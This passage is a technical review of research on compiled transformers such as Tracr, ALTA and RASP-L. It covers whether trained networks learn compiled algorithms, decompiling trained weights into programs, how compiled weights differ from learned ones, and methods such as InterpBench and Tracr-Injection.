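Depth-first search has longer and more complicated traces, so Saldyt and Kambhampati checked whether this caused the difference in accuracy. When they lengthened the breadth-first traces by adding one neighbour at a time, accuracy was still 92.9%. When they simplified the depth-first traces, accuracy stayed at 11.7%. They conclude that gradient descent learns shallow, parallel algorithms best.

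They cite ALTA's parity result in support, placing Sum + Modulo in the complexity class NC and the sequential program outside it. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. But it classifies problems rather than programs, so parity belongs to it whichever program computes it. The parity result fits a preference for shallow algorithms, but it provides no evidence about problems that have no shallow algorithm.

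Traces did not help Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks, but ALTA's MLP learned the sequential parity program perfectly from them. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks had to learn every weight, with the traces as additional outputs to predict. In ALTA's experiment, the attention heads were already correct and the MLP received each variable in its own dimensions, so it only had to learn one small step. Traces may well be effective only when this much of the solution is already provided.

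The trained graph networks also used different mechanisms from the compiled ones. Even for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, their attention resembled the compiled pattern only slightly in the first steps and then diverged. Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relation between a network's accuracy and how closely it followed the original algorithm. In some runs, depending on the order of the training data, further training moved a compiled network away from its correct solution.

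### Making the loop easier to find

Training can reach looped solutions under better conditions. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that repeat the same layers, with the number of repetitions depending on the problem's difficulty. Training uses the number of steps and the final answer, but no intermediate values. On parity, copying and addition, these networks generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines. Shaw and colleagues' shared-weight networks, by contrast, ran 8 or 40 layers on every string. Tying the number of steps to the problem strongly encourages the network to do a fixed share of the work in each step.

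Changing the loss is another option. In their 2025 work on description length, Shaw and colleagues added up the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights and the number needed to describe the correct answers given the network. For weights $h$, inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, the total is

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

where $\alpha(h)$ is a probability assigned to the weights in advance. A suitable choice of $\alpha$ makes networks that follow short programs cheap. On an algorithmic task, a solution that Shaw and colleagues constructed by hand scored well under a differentiable version of this objective and generalised strongly. Standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such a solution. The objective favoured the simple program, so in this case the search was at fault.

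### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suggested, more optimistically, that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training set, if length is measured in a language they called RASP-L. This language removes operations from RASP that are possible in principle but hard to learn. Its variables are small whole numbers, and a program can compare positions or move to an adjacent one but cannot do other arithmetic with them. RASP-L also adds minimum and maximum to RASP's averaging.

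Under the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, a decoder-only transformer that fully fits its training set is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Four of the tasks tested have simple RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. For example, networks trained to count in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols have no simple RASP-L program. On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in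 training.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to work out how to change a task to make it learnable. When the network could write the running parity after each 1, with letters marking the positions, most runs trained on more than 35 bits solved parity for 50 bits. Writing the digits of a sum from right to left also helped, because the network could then compute each carry from the digit it had just written. Addition in the usual order has a much longer RASP-L program. Networks learned to extend addition in this order to longer carries only when the training set contained many sums with long chains of carries, which rule out shortcuts.

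ALTA's notion of minimality explains some of RASP-L's restrictions. Zhou and colleagues excluded position arithmetic and the sum-and-modulo method for parity because both seemed hard to learn. Shaw and colleagues point out that programs using them are not minimal for any training set of limited-length inputs, since longer inputs need rules or embeddings that no training input uses.

However, the sequential parity program is long in RASP-L, which has no loops, while in ALTA it has only 7 rules. RASP-L's measure predicted that ordinary training would fail on this task and ALTA's did not, probably because program length in RASP-L grows with the number of layers.

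Zhou and colleagues describe their conjecture as phenomenological. They predict which tasks networks will learn but do not claim that the learned weights resemble compiled ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* questions whether even this prediction holds for large networks, because they mix many computations chaotically at random initialisation. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but the existence of such a program would not make learning easy for a large transformer.

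Theory offers limited support so far. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough to learn a program in C-RASP, the variant with only truth values and counts. For a student with $L$ layers, width $d$ and weights that can take $Q$ different values, the number needed for an error rate below $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{L\,d \log Q}{\varepsilon}$$

This bound on the number of training examples grows with $d$, whereas the number of weights grows with $d^2$. But the learner in the proof repeatedly draws all its weights at random until a network fits the training set. The bound doesn't cover the number of draws, which could be extremely large. It therefore does not apply directly to gradient descent.

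### Extracting programs from trained transformers

We cannot tell from a network's behaviour alone which algorithm it has learned. To investigate this, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reverses compilation by turning the weights of trained transformers into programs. Its language, D-RASP, keeps `select` and `aggregate` but uses softmax weights instead of zeros and ones.

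The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every route information can take from the input through the attention heads. This translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the network's depth. The second stage removes every line that the output does not depend on and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple ones such as "key equals query". Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

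They trained small GPT-2-style networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Generalised and decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The full translations of two networks that find the most frequent symbol had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but both shrank to the same three-line program. This program attends equally to all positions, which gives the share of each symbol, and uses these shares directly as the output scores.

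The network that copies strings without repeated symbols used the method Zhou and colleagues predicted. One head records the symbol before each position. Another attends to the position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and copies the symbol at that position. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program uses averaging to compute the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and an MLP compares these shares to determine which symbols may come next.

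The sorting network learned a different method from the counting one that Tracr compiles. It writes the sorted list after the input, one number at a time. At each step, it attends to the numbers larger than the one it has just written, and most strongly to the smallest of them. When sorting 10, 15, 4, 9, for example, it writes 10 after 9. This method is also a short program, and it suits a network that can read its own output.

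In this main comparison, none of the networks that failed to generalise gave a short program under the same criterion. The algorithmic tasks that every network failed were parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols. The parity network scored 94% on the training lengths and 63% on the longest inputs, and attempts to replace its layer normalisation failed. Its algorithm is therefore still unknown, as is whether trained parity networks count ones and look up the result.

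A failed decompilation does not prove that a network has no simple algorithm. For all five language networks that generalised but did not decompile, the method failed at the step that replaces layer normalisation. One of these networks handles brackets nested at most three deep, yet the method succeeded on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether erratic behaviour on long inputs was obscuring a simple program. They took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor beyond that, and looked for programs that matched them only up to 50. This let them simplify three of the six. A network can therefore be highly accurate on the training lengths even when this method cannot reduce its mechanism to a few lines.

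Even when a short program can solve a task, a network may not learn it until late in training. After 1,400 steps, a network trained to copy strings with no repeated symbols was 99.9% accurate on the training lengths and 81% accurate on the longest inputs, but it could not be decompiled into a program. By the end of training, its accuracy had risen to 100% and 99%, and it could be decompiled.

The random starting weights also matter. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight learnable algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. All ten networks for finding the most frequent symbol decompiled to the same program, although their surviving connections formed seven different graphs. On counting, only one of the ten networks generalised, and it was also the only one that decompiled. Among these additional networks, the link between generalising and having a short program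 was weaker than in the main comparison. Two networks for an interleaved majority task decompiled without generalising, and three networks for copying strings without repeated pairs of symbols generalised without decompiling.

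## Which design choices make compiled weights unlike learned ones

Even when training finds a method that a compiler could have used, the learned weights look very different from compiled ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) compares three networks for `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x": a Tracr network, a network trained in the ordinary way, and a network trained to follow the compiled circuit. The comparison uses a histogram of the entries in the matrix with which each network's first MLP writes to the residual stream. The KL divergence between histograms, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the Tracr network and the ordinary one, but only 0.16 between the two trained networks.

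These values depend on the histogram's bin width, so the contrast between them matters more than either number. In the compiled network, this matrix has a single nonzero entry, the 1 that writes `is_x`. The network's only working head and only working MLP together have 420 weights, counting every entry of the QK and OV matrices, and 19 are nonzero. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and hardly any of them end up at exactly zero.

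Shuffling a weight matrix would break the network without changing the histogram of its weights, so Gupta and colleagues also compared the networks' behaviour. They ran ACDC, the circuit-search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, at different levels of strictness, replaced the discarded components with their average outputs, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracy was 0.57 for Tracr networks and 0.80 for networks trained to follow a circuit.

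Several choices in the compilers contribute to the difference. Some are necessary for the computation, while others only made the compilers easier to write.

### Private dimensions and zero weights

Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. Each nonzero weight therefore connects two named coordinates, such as `tokens:x` and `is_x`, and most weights are zero.

Aligning the variables with the coordinates is purely a convenience. For any rotation matrix $R$, a compiler could replace the stream $x$ with $xR$ and adjust the weights to match:

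$$W_{QK} \to R^{\top} W_{QK} R, \quad W_{OV} \to R^{\top} W_{OV} R, \quad W_1 \to R^{\top} W_1, \quad W_2 \to W_2 R$$

Since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, all attention scores and hidden units stay the same, but nearly all the zeros disappear. Some of the regularity would survive. For example, the OV matrix in `frac_prevs` reads from one direction and writes to another, so it has rank 1 in any basis.

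Trained models also use superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They described the model's internal states with a dictionary of 10 million features, far more than a residual stream has dimensions. Ten of these features track the number of characters in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65. The ten features lie close to a curve in a space of only six dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

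The same model does keep some variables apart. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Separate subspaces can therefore occur in learned weights, but Tracr is unrealistic in giving every variable its own subspace in every layer, along labelled axes.

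### All-or-nothing attention

Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, which makes attention practically all-or-nothing. Attention in trained models is often graded. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose attention to the previous newline rises and falls with the number of characters left in the line.

Trained attention also loses its focus on long inputs. If one position out of $n$ scores higher than all the others by $s$, its weight is

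$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-s}}$$

If the selected token's score is 10 above the others, its attention weight falls to a half at about 22,000 tokens. With Tracr's gap of 100, that would take about $10^{43}$ tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that attention must eventually spread out as inputs grow, because a finite vocabulary limits the gap between scores. The proof applies to Tracr too, but the spreading would only matter at lengths no input will reach.

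A compiler needs a large factor to get exact averages, though 100 is more than short inputs require. RASP itself allows only yes-or-no selectors, and Lindner and colleagues note that this limits which algorithms the language can express. The D-RASP language of Huang and colleagues avoids this restriction by using softmax weights directly.

### Attention to the first token

Trained models use the BOS token in a very similar way to Tracr, even though Tracr's use of it looks artificial. Barbero and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the BOS token in a typical prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

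One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B behaves much like a compiled head. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to BOS. Of the vectors the head can copy, the one from BOS is the shortest, so attending to BOS changes the residual stream very little. In Tracr, the OV matrix's row for BOS is exactly zero.

The purpose seems to differ, however. Tracr needs the default only for selectors that pick nothing, while Barbero and colleagues argue that large models use it to stop information from different tokens from mixing too much over many layers. When they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the other tokens much more without the BOS token.

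A compiler that allows empty selectors can hardly avoid an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyzes a task much like a RASP `aggregate`, in which the network must output the mean of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. With a single layer of softmax attention, the error can approach zero only if nearly all the attention at every non-trigger position goes to a fixed sink token. In a network with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Softmax networks trained on the task developed sinks, but networks with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, solved it without one.

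ALTA doesn't need an attention sink because its programs must not use the output of an empty selector. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that sinks also form at the first position in models that have no BOS token, so a sink doesn't require a special token.

*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that trained attention sinks, besides absorbing attention, carry global information that influences the output. In `frac_prevs`, by contrast, the BOS position holds the same values for every input.

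### Numbers on curves

Trained models tend to store numbers in a form somewhere between the compilers' one-hot vectors and single dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' internal state for a number $a$ is approximately a linear function of nine quantities:

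$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ and } \ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ describes a circle, and the circles and the straight line $a$ together form a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 all have the angle 108°. Adding numbers means adding angles. For 7 + 8, the angles 252° and 288° add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 5, the last digit of 15.

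To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced its state for that number. The table shows how much each replacement raised the score of the right answer, at the layer where it worked best:

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The model's full state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
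| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The principal components are the directions in which the states vary most. The helix did better than these components on subtraction but worse on dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so the representation probably has further structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents character counts from 1 to 150 along a curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average states for different counts, while a one-hot vector would need 150 dimensions. A linear probe, which estimates the count as a weighted sum of the state's entries, explains 98.5% of the variance, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model stores the count along a single line.

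A single line would not be enough, they explain, for the same reason that Tracr requires categorical keys: the attention score could not peak at a match. On a circle, it can:

$$\cos\theta_q \cos\theta_k + \sin\theta_q \sin\theta_k = \cos(\theta_q - \theta_k)$$

This is largest when the angles are equal, and a QK matrix that rotates one of them moves the peak by a fixed amount. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some heads use such a rotation to compare the current count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous newline. For any line width, their attention peaks when the count is slightly below the width.

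One circle would not distinguish 150 counts very well. If they were evenly spaced, a neighbouring count would score only 0.0009 below the exact match, compared with 1 below for one-hot vectors. Even after multiplication by 100, the neighbour would get 92% as much attention as the exact match. A curve that bends through more dimensions separates neighbours better but makes some distant counts slightly similar. The result is still imprecise, as probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the model had a typical error of 5 characters.

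A compiler could also store numbers on curves, but it would lose generality. If each number is stored in $d$ dimensions, the table of scores for all queries and keys has rank at most $d$. One-hot vectors allow any table. The equality test for 150 values has a table of rank 150, so six dimensions can only approximate it.

### Layer normalisation and clipped ReLU

Tracr's numerical encoding is possible because the compiler leaves out layer normalisation. Normalisation fixes the length of the state vector, so a number has to affect its direction. If a state consists of a count $n$ and a constant 1, the vector $(n, 1)$ is 45° from the constant's axis for a count of 1 and 84° for 10, but the directions for 100 and 101 differ by only 0.006°. Gurnee and colleagues mention this as another disadvantage of storing a count along a line. One-hot codes all have the same length, so a compiler that used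 only these could add normalisation more easily.

ALTA's clipped ReLU keeps each hidden unit between 0 and 1, but it isn't essential, because two ordinary ReLUs can compute the same function. In the layer that applies the rules, a single ordinary ReLU would be enough if the inputs were exact, because the sum passed to it would never exceed 1.

The hidden units of trained models are less specific than those of compiled ones. In GPT-J, the input to an important unit rises and falls periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so one unit responds to many different additions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 units, 1% of the total, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts with all the others fixed at their averages. A Tracr table for the same additions would need 10,000 units, each active for only one pair of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B differs even more from a compiled network because its MLPs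 multiply two projections of the input together, which neither compiler does.

### One component for each operation

In a Tracr network, each `aggregate` has its own attention head, and the program fails without that head. Trained models divide the work among many components. For addition in GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' total effect. Of the 20 heads, 11 bring the two numbers to the last position, five pass the answer to the output, and four do some of both.

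Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting heads use the previous newline much as Tracr's `selector_width` uses the BOS token, by measuring how much attention it receives. At the start of a line, such a head attends only to the newline. After a certain number of tokens, it begins to spread its attention over the tokens of the line, so the attention left on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head multiplies that count by an average token length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

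Each head gives only a rough estimate of the count, and the heads' outputs change at different distances from the newline. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%. The model also needs several heads to estimate how much of the line is left. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and others with different offsets distinguish the two cases. According to Gurnee and colleagues, one head cannot produce a strongly curved representation from inputs that are not already curved, but the sum of several heads can.

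Gupta and colleagues provide a measurement of how the work is spread in GPT-2 small. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by hand. Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's output with its output on a different sentence and counted how often the model's answer changed:

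| Components of GPT-2 small | Average share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| In the published circuit | 2.8% |
| Outside it, except the first MLP | 0.9% |

When the same test was run on 16 small networks trained to follow Tracr circuits, the median circuit component changed the answer every time in 11 of them. The low figures for GPT-2 suggest that its components can substitute for one another. But some components outside the published GPT-2 circuit had larger effects than some inside it, so the circuit may also be partly wrong.

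A compiler needs a one-to-one match between operations and components so that researchers can say exactly which component does what. An algorithm can run just as well with several components for each operation.

### Single answers instead of probabilities

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components raise some probabilities and lower others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature activates when the next word would run over the end of the line. In a text where the next word is "aluminum", it makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features activate when a word just fits, and make a newline less likely.

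RASP and ALTA programs compute one definite value at each position. Shaw and colleagues apply a softmax to the one-hot output and take the largest entry. The softmax probabilities don't measure confidence, because with ten possible outputs the correct one always gets $e/(e + 9)$, or about 23%.

This is convenient, but it is also a limit of both languages currently. Lindner and colleagues think RASP could be extended to probabilistic computation.

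### Recovering programs from Tracr weights

Tracr's weights are so regular that another neural network can learn to read them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. The transformer receives each weight matrix as one long vector, along with the matrix's shape, type and position in the network, and writes the program one token at a time.

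Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, the decompiler always saw the correct beginning of the program and only had to predict the next token. In the other, it had to continue from its own output:

| Result | Correct beginning given | Own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same behaviour as the original | 41% | 73% |

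The higher figures in the last column probably reflect consistency, since the decompiler can follow up on its own earlier choices.

A decompiled program can differ from the original and still be as accurate as the weights allow. In one example, the original applies a function to a count, and the decompiler chooses a different function that agrees with it on all numbers from 0 upwards. Because a count is never negative and Tracr's lookup tables contain only the values it has inferred, the two programs have the same weights. It is therefore impossible to tell from the weights which one the programmer wrote.

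The 73% probably overstates how often the decompiler recovers the mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% behaved like at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, so a decompiled program can easily have the right behaviour but the wrong mechanism. About 5% were exact duplicates, so some test programs probably also appeared in training.

Thurnherr and Riesen did not try their decompiler on trained networks. They point out that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and that the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Huang and colleagues' step-by-step simplification does work on some trained transformers.

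### Testing interpretability methods

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar because a method may pass them by exploiting the networks' tidy basis. They also warn that a method that relies on features found only in trained models may fail these tests.

Setting a component's output to zero is a common way to test whether it matters, and it suits Tracr well because zero in a compiled network usually means that a component contributes nothing. In a trained network, a component may always add the same constant, and later layers may depend on it. One of Gupta and colleagues' trained networks compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets. Its answers did not change when they replaced the outputs of components outside its circuit with outputs from another input, but when they set those outputs to zero, the median component changed the answer on 75% of inputs.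 A method that uses zeros could therefore find the correct circuit in a Tracr network and a wrong one in a trained network with the same circuit. Conmy and colleagues got their perfect results on two Tracr networks by replacing discarded connections with zeros.

On most of the 16 tasks, ACDC identified the circuit at least as accurately in the Tracr network as in the network trained to follow the same circuit.

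Gradient-based methods may have the opposite problem. They estimate a component's importance from how much a tiny change in it would affect the output. If a head gives a position the weight $A$, the derivative of $A$ with respect to that position's score is $A(1 - A)$. For a Tracr head that selects a single position, this is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The query and the key would therefore appear to hardly matter, although they determine which value the head copies. This failure would result from Tracr's temperature factor and might not occur in a trained model.

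Tracr networks have no features in superposition for sparse autoencoders to separate. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on the networks they trained either, because each network performs only one task and has too few features.

More realistic test networks can change which method looks best. In an earlier comparison, which included Tracr networks, ACDC and subnetwork probing did about equally well. On Gupta and colleagues' networks, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$). But these networks may be unusual in having very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they matched the circuit perfectly. Small gradients may have hurt subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients. Edge attribution patching did worst of all, but a version that averages gradients over several points between two inputs did about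 as well as ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. This makes the benchmark a minimum bar, but a method could also fail because of something peculiar to the test networks, so researchers need to check for that before rejecting it.

After calibrating their measure of shared algorithms on RASP transformers, Sun and Toneva applied it to trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them.

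## Making compiled weights resemble learned ones, and adding them to trained models

Compiled networks differ from learned ones in having labelled axes, mostly zero weights, all-or-nothing attention and a single component for each operation. Researchers have tried to reduce these differences by rotating the coordinates, compressing the residual stream, or training a new network around a compiled circuit. Others add compiled circuits to an already trained language model.

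### Rotating the basis

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream of a compiled network so that its variables no longer line up with individual coordinates. Anyone who knows the rotation can still read every variable exactly, so the program still correctly describes the network.

The rotation leaves the hidden units unchanged, so they are as easy to interpret individually as before. Each feature also still has its own direction, so the network has no superposition.

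### Compressing the residual stream

To create superposition, Lindner and colleagues compress the stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. They use one matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. A layer's output passes through $W$ on its way into the stream, and a layer's input passes through $W^{\top}$ on its way out. If $h$ is the compressed stream, each layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{layer}(h\,W^{\top})\,W$$

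The embedding, every layer and the output step use the same $W$. Gradient descent trains only this matrix and leaves the compiled weights frozen. For `frac_prevs` with $d = 6$, it adjusts 84 numbers.

Let $x$ be the sum of everything the embedding and the layers have written, in the original coordinates. The compressed stream is then $xW$, and the next layer reads $xWW^{\top}$. If $WW^{\top}$ were the identity matrix, every layer would read exactly what earlier layers had written. This is impossible when $d$ is smaller than $D$, so some features have to overlap or disappear. (The paper labels its plot of these overlaps $W^{\top}W$, but for a matrix of this shape the table of features is $WW^{\top}$.)

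The loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(o_i(x) - \hat o_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled network's final output, $o_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the same quantities in the compressed network. The first term favors correct answers, and the second is meant to make the compressed network follow the same steps as the compiled one. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two terms equally and report that other weightings gave similar results.

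The compressed `frac_prevs` network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as the original did with 14, but got worse below 6. Ten of the original dimensions matter to the program: `tokens:x`, the BOS token, the constant `one`, the five indices, and the two computed variables. At a width of 6, these ten cannot each have their own dimension.

Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions to see which features shared dimensions. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own, and the letters a, b and c, which the program never uses, disappeared. The indices ended up in overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one index is active at each position. `tokens:x` and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry the same information. Principal component analysis keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not a later layer needs them,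 and it did not separate useful features from useless ones.

The compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original network stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiler had stored it as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number.

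Compressing a compiled network to make it more realistic can therefore make the compiler's annotations inaccurate. A researcher who used those annotations to test an interpretability method would mark it wrong for correctly finding that the compressed network stores the target position as a number. This mismatch arose even though training changed only one matrix and half the loss penalised departures from the original steps. Lindner and colleagues mention looser versions, such as using a different projection for each layer or also training other weights. These could make the network more realistic, but they would also give it more ways to depart from the program.

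Compression also leaves much of the compiled structure in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that all-zero components stay zero, since multiplying a zero matrix by $W$ on either side gives zero. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the first attention block and the last MLP still do nothing.

### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues train an ordinary transformer from scratch, using only the circuit from the Tracr network, and not its compiled weights, to specify what each of the transformer's components should do.

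Their method relies on interchange interventions, which run a network on one input, the base, but replace one component's output with its output on another input, the source. For example, `frac_prevs` normally returns [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2] for the base "xacx". If the first MLP's output comes from the source "acxa" instead, `is_x` becomes [0, 0, 1, 0], and the Tracr network returns [0, 0, 1/3, 1/4]. A trained network that uses its own first MLP for the same purpose should return these fractions after the same replacement.

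Let $T$ be the Tracr network and $N$ the network in training. $T_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the output of $T$ on the base $b$ when component $V$ behaves as it would on the source $s$. $\Pi(V)$ is the counterpart of $V$ in $N$, $U$ is a component of $N$ without a counterpart in $T$, and $y_b$ is the correct output. Training combines three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{interchange:}\quad & \mathrm{Loss}\big(T_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
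\text{strictness:}\quad & \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
\text{behaviour:}\quad & \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an existing method. It penalises the model when replacing a component outside the circuit changes the answer. Without this loss, such components can take part in the computation unnoticed. For example, two heads outside the circuit could add $x$ and $-x$ to the output. These would cancel in normal use and whenever training replaced only a circuit component, but replacing one of the two heads would change the answer.

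The new networks have up to four heads per layer, whereas Tracr's usually have one or two, so some heads fall outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each Tracr head to a random head in the same layer and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every intervention on held-out inputs, whether inside or outside the circuit, gave the required result.

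They then measured how often replacing a component's output changed the network's answer. In networks trained with the strictness loss, components inside the circuit had a large effect and those outside it had little, as in the original Tracr networks. In networks trained without it, some components outside the circuit also had large effects. The distinction also held when they replaced outputs with averages, but not with zeros, because the strictness loss still lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant. Training only encourages this contribution to stay constant, and only on inputs like those used for the task.

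This approach eases the dilemma because the program specifies which head or MLP computes `is_x`, but not how that component encodes it, so a one-hot vector and a single number are equally acceptable. Interventions then directly test what the program does specify, but only on a sample of inputs, whereas a compiler is meant to produce weights that work for every input in its range.

Gupta and colleagues based 85 of the full benchmark's 86 networks on Tracr circuits, 59 from an existing collection of RASP programs and 26 from programs that GPT-4 wrote. The remaining network follows a hand-coded version of the indirect object identification circuit, which shows that the method doesn't need RASP. In this circuit, one component finds a repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all other names. Each component corresponds to a whole layer of the trained network.

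Sun and Toneva used the method to produce their 600 variants of six RASP transformers. The variants differ in architecture as well as weights, and all reach at least 96% accuracy. Those below 100% produce different outputs from their program on some inputs, so the program describes them only approximately.

### Distilling a compiled program into GPT-2

The benchmark's networks have realistic weights but still perform only one task each. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to put RASP algorithms into GPT-2-large, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They compiled three programs with Tracr's causal option. One adds two numbers, one counts the letter "x" in a sequence, and one checks separately whether each type of bracket is balanced.

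They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{ALG}} + L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ measures errors on the task, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text. $L_{\text{ALG}}$ compares GPT-2's residual stream with that of the compiled Tracr network. A learned linear map translates GPT-2's residual stream after each of its early layers into the Tracr network's coordinates, and the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the translated stream and the Tracr network's, averaged over the layers.

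GPT-2 could satisfy $L_{\text{ALG}}$ by writing the program's variables into its stream and then ignoring them. To prevent this, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the stream after the last matched layer into the part that the linear map can read and the rest. During training, they replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example in the batch, so later layers had to rely on the readable part.

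All three tasks became easy for the model:

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Here, ordinary fine-tuning means the same training without $L_{\text{ALG}}$ or the replacement step. General language ability hardly changed. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4 on a text by Shakespeare.

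Tracr-Injection lets a researcher decode GPT-2's residual stream into named variables. For a prompt containing "[(])", these variables include running counts of the opening and closing brackets of each type, and the result at the end is "true".

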